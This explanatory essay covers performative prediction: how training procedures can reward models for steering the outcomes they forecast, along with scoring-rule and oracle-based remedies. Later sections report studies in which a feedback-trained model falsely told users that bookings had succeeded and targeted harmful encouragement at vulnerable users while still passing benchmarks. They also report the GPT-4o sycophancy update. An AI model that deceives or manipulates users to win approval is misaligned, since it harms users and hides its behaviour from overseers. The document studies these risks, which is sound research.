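Retraining is guaranteed to converge if εβ/γ is below 1. For a single forecast with squared loss, this factor equals the sensitivity, which can be roughly estimated from the Wisconsin study. About 6% of pupils had a moderate-risk label, which covered scores from 0.755 to 0.815, so each 0.01 of that range contained about 1% of pupils. If a retrained model lowered all scores by 0.01, about 1% of pupils would move from moderate to high risk and another 1% from low to moderate. With the estimated effects of 4.8 and 2.2 percentage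 points, the state's graduation rate would rise by 0.07 points. The sensitivity, or how far the outcome moves relative to the scores, is therefore about 0.07, and only about 0.19 if both effects are at the upper ends of their intervals.

By this estimate, the reaction is weak on average across all pupils. For a single pupil, the jump in the probability of graduating at a cut-off can still make every forecast wrong, but if the jump is small, the best forecast is only slightly wrong. Suppose a pupil would graduate with probability 73% if labelled moderate-risk and 77.8% if labelled high-risk, and the cut-off is 75.5%. No forecast for her is correct, but one just below the cut-off is only 2.3 percentage points too low. Whenever a jump rules out a correct forecast, some forecast next to the cut-off is wrong by at most about half the jump.

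Search engines use scores directly to decide what people see, and the jump is much larger. If the predicted click rates of the top two results differ by 0.01, changing one prediction by slightly more than that can swap them. The result that drops to second place then loses about 0.19 in click rate, almost 19 times the change in its forecast. Averaged over all queries, the reaction would exceed the change in the forecast, putting the factor above 1, if the top two results were within 0.01 of each other in more than about 5% of queries. The browser experiment did not measure this share.

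It is therefore reasonable to assume a weak reaction in a system like Wisconsin's, where a prediction is advice that schools may ignore, but that assumption needs to be tested for a platform that ranks results by its own predictions.

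## Does training reward a model for influencing what it predicts?

A search engine that ranks results by its own click forecasts can make those forecasts more accurate by learning what users want, or by steering users towards results whose clicks are easier to predict. Whether training favours steering depends largely on which data the developer uses to compare candidate models.

### Fixed data, induced data and live results

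In the forecast example with s = 0.6, suppose a developer has to choose between publishing 0.5 and 0.7. In records collected under the forecast 0.5, the outcome occurs half the time, so 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25 and 0.7 has a loss of 0.29. A developer who relies on these records chooses 0.5. If the developer instead publishes each forecast in a different city, 0.7 has the lower loss, 0.242, because publishing it raises the probability of the outcome to 62% in its city. A developer who compares the two cities' losses would therefore choose 0.7, even without knowing that people react to the forecast or wanting them to.

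Common training procedures differ in the same way:

| Procedure | Data that determine a candidate's score | What the procedure favours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on a fixed collection of text | The same text for every candidate | The best fit to that text |
| Repeated retraining | Data induced by the previous model | Stable models |
| Reinforcement learning from user feedback | Users' reactions to the candidate's own replies | Replies that bring about approval |
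| Population-based training on live data | Recent results, which depend on the candidate's earlier outputs | Candidates that make their later cases easier |
| Choosing among deployed versions | The results each version produced | Versions with good results, including those that steer |

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls training consequence-blind if the training data don't depend causally on the model's outputs. Pretraining a language model on human-written text meets this condition. Suppose half of all texts begin with word A and half with word B. The same word always follows A, while any of eight words can follow B with equal probability. A model that favoured A would generate more predictable text. During training, however, it receives the actual first word before it predicts the second, so favouring A doesn't lower the loss on the second word. Giving A a probability of 0.9 instead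 of 0.5 would only raise the average logarithmic loss on the first word, from 0.69 to 1.20.

A transformer may still predict one word less accurately and later ones more accurately, because training also adjusts its early computations to help with later predictions. This divides the model's limited capacity between predictions, but it doesn't reward the model for making the text more predictable.

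When models are pretrained on text that earlier models wrote, a model's outputs can affect its successor's data. This can lead to model collapse, but each round of training still treats its text as fixed, as in repeated retraining. An earlier model gets no reward for having written predictable text unless the developer chooses between families of models by how well their later generations predict. It is less clear what happens when a model recognizes that the text it is predicting resembles its own.

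A model can still learn to steer outcomes when its training is consequence-blind. For example, a model that imitates human writers also imitates manipulative ones. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model trained only on historical data might generalize to steering once it can influence the outcome.

### How selection reveals a hidden incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested what happens when a developer adds selection based on results to ordinary training. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. An incentive for such a shift exists if the shift would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the system would not learn to respond to it even with unlimited capacity and training.

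In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly forecasts two random numbers with mean 0, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if its forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next step. Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. A learner that always forecasts 0 then has an average total squared loss of 2 per step, while one that keeps its second forecast just above 0.5 has a loss of about 1.25.

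Ordinary gradient descent passes this test. It adjusts each forecast to lower the current loss, and a high second forecast lowers the loss only in the next step. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner whose second forecast drifts above 0.5 gets easier data and a lower loss, so the procedure is more likely to copy it. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, although the loss function was the same.

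In a second test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward, while cooperating adds 1 to the next one. An agent trained to maximize only its current reward should always defect. Yet an agent trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, without any selection between learners. The agent had mostly tried defecting right after other defections, when rewards were low, and cooperating right after other cooperation, when they were higher. It therefore attributed the effect of the previous move to the current one. So training for immediate reward doesn't reliably prevent an agent from giving up current reward to increase later rewards.

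Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article makes a user more interested in its topic, and users who don't like the top article visit less often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but users' interests also changed faster and more. When recommenders were equally accurate, those from population-based training caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below it. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it can only show that selection amplifies that change.

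The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If a learner makes later data easier, the next learner in that copy benefits, so the first gains no advantage over its rivals. Context swapping reduced steering in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the recommender simulation. To use it, a real platform would need separate groups of users who don't influence each other.

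### Why a proper score doesn't ensure a correct forecast

Some forecasters, such as paid experts or very capable AI systems, might deliberately choose forecasts to maximize their score. A client can encourage honest forecasts by using a proper scoring rule. Let S(q, r) be the expected score of forecast q when the outcome has probability r, where higher scores are better. The rule is proper if S(r, r) ≥ S(q, r) for all q and r, and strictly proper if the inequality is strict whenever q ≠ r. Negative squared loss is strictly proper.

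This definition keeps r fixed while q varies, which assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and lets the forecaster maximize S(q, R(q)).

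For a yes-or-no outcome, a short calculation shows what goes wrong. Every proper score has the form

S(q, r) = G(q) + g(q)(r − q),

where G is a convex function and g is its slope. Replacing r with R(q) and differentiating gives

g′(q)(R(q) − q) + g(q)R′(q).

At a correct forecast, R(q) = q, so the first term is zero. The second term is zero only if g(q) or R′(q) is zero. Otherwise, the forecaster can raise its expected score by moving away from the correct forecast. For squared loss, g(q) = 2q − 1, so a correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if it is ½ or if a small change in it wouldn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these cases have probability zero when the response comes from a broad class of smooth random functions.

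The same equation gives the size of the error. At an optimal forecast between 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so under squared loss

q − R(q) = R′(q)(q − ½).

The error is therefore at most L/2 if a change in the forecast moves the outcome probability by at most L times as much. In the coin example, L is 0.2 and the optimal forecast is 0.833, so the error is 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067, which is the gap between the forecast and the coin's probability of 0.767. When L is below 1, the distance between the optimal forecast and the correct one is at most 1/(1 − L) times the distance between the optimal forecast and the probability it produces.

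Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and random linear responses. Across 948 cases, the Euclidean distance between the optimal forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10.

For yes-or-no outcomes, a different score can make the error as small as desired. For instance, with g(q) = e^(20q), the error is R′(q)/20, which is at most 0.01 if L = 0.2. But this score penalizes a small misstatement about 150 times as heavily near 0.75 as near 0.5, so a model trained on it might learn little about events whose probability is near 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score that keeps the error this small has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

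Even a score that led to correct forecasts could influence which of them comes true. In one of their examples, an AI system forecasts the chance of a bank run for a newspaper, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. The expected squared loss is 0.24 at 60% but 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. The score therefore favours 10% and 90% equally, even though a bank run is much more likely at 90%.

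Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training methods, such as repeated retraining, that treat the outcome distribution as fixed while adjusting the forecast. If these methods converge, they reach a correct forecast, but which one depends on the starting point rather than the score. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), written with the help of an AI assistant, proposes reporting a set of values so that the forecaster can't choose among self-fulfilling answers. The set shrinks to a single forecast when publishing it doesn't affect the outcome. However, it is difficult to elicit honest sets with proper scores.

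### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

A client could also remove the forecast's influence from the cases that determine the score. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Its counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that a separate mechanism occasionally hides an answer from the users. If only these hidden answers are scored, the oracle gains nothing by making an answer self-fulfilling.

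In the election example, the candidate would win 60% of the vote if no forecast were published, but 56% if a forecast of 60% were published. A counterfactual oracle would answer 60%, and publishing that answer would make it wrong. This is desirable for a warning, since someone who asks about a future accident wants to know what will happen if nobody acts so that they can try to prevent it. But a campaign that wants to know the actual result needs a forecast that accounts for the effect of its own publication.

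The method also scores only the hidden answers, so hiding one answer in a hundred yields just 100 scored cases from 10,000 forecasts. Hiding an important warning could lead to deaths. Hiding one answer also doesn't undo the influence of earlier published ones, and an oracle that planned ahead could in principle use its published answers to make later hidden cases easier to predict. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the system predicts what would happen if its answer stayed hidden. Users can then read every answer, but the oracle must correctly model a world that nobody observes.

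### Scoring competing forecasters

Another option is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the client might take. If the forecasts affect the outcome only through the client's action, they can't change the outcome once that action is fixed. But the client uses the forecasts to choose the action, so the forecaster can still influence that choice.

Hudson illustrates this with an example by Othman and Sandholm. A client wants an outcome that has a probability of 0.5 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If the forecaster is honest, the client takes action 1 and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that action 1 has only a 0.2 chance of success, the client takes action 2 and the expected score rises to −0.56, because the outcome of action 2 is easier to predict.

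Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the other's. For each action, the client believes the more favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best. If one forecaster gives action 1 a probability of 0.2 while the other honestly gives 0.5, the client still takes action 1, and the dishonest forecaster scores 0.22 less than the other on average. Even if it could steer the client towards an action whose outcome is easier to predict, both scores would rise equally and the difference would not change. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the client takes the best action and receives honest forecasts for it. Only zero-sum scores can achieve this without favouring particular outcomes.

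Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained on an ordinary score steered the client towards predictable actions, so they became accurate about the actions taken but less accurate across all actions. Zero-sum training prevented this and also reduced steering in models that had already learned to steer.

The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If they know the same about action 1 but one knows more about action 2, the better-informed forecaster can expect to outscore its rival only if the client takes action 2, so it again has a reason to steer the client. Hudson found no such dishonesty when slightly different versions of the same model competed, but that is a limited test. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecast can still influence what he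 orders there.

### Optimizing for users' approval

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat actions that received a high reward. When the reward is a user's rating, the model's reply helps cause that rating, so training rewards any influence on the user that raises it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They repeatedly updated Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, to favour highly rated replies. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a user asked the model to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if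 the user wanted approval for them.

When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it mainly to them and to behave appropriately with the rest. Giving every user such encouragement would have lowered the average rating, but the model could tell the groups apart from background information about the users. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, barely changed.

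Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing in safety data improved the models' scores on standard tests but had little effect on harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more. But in the booking setting, the model trained with this filter stopped lying and instead discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect.

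These settings differ in how much the model influences users. In the therapy and political conversations, it could earn approval by agreeing with what users already wanted or believed. In another setting, the model learned to make users who were unsure about doing something harmful more likely to do it. This is a clear case of steering, but the model was rewarded for it because the simulation was built on the assumption that users who took the harmful action would enjoy it and give better ratings afterwards. The study had no real users, so it doesn't show how often such effects occur in practice.

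### The GPT-4o update

A deployed system provides some evidence about real users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

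The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the user ratings contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

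User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI compared versions on a small group of users, who seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched the update because of the favourable results. User reactions shaped both the training and the choice between versions, so the choice could not correct a bias in the training. OpenAI's account shows that people can prefer agreeable replies in the short term, but it doesn't measure whether those replies changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour.

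*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that studies disagree about the role of training on human feedback partly because they measure sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer when a user objects, which also depends on how firmly the model held the answer. Suppose an objection divides the odds of the original answer by four. A model that gave the answer a probability of 55% drops to 23% and switches, while one that gave it 95% drops only to 83% and doesn't. The first model appears much more sycophantic, although the objection had the same effect on the odds in both. According to the paper, the training that follows pretraining changes how firmly a model holds its answers far more than it changes the effect of the user's claim.

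### Steering and intent

A system can learn to influence the data it predicts without intending to. In the first test by Krueger and colleagues, the learner consisted of only two adjustable forecasts and could not plan, but selection still favoured learners that made their later data easier to predict.

Intent is harder to judge in language models because they can write out reasons for what they do. Williams and colleagues had a model trained on the therapy conversations write down its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, often described plans to manipulate or deceive users for their own good, and in rare cases gave openly harmful motives. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent from this reasoning, because it may not reflect how the model actually arrives at a reply, and because training had distorted it towards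 whatever earned high ratings, even though the training data contained no written reasoning. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't settle the question either, since it covers only the model's behaviour, its rewards and the company's tests.
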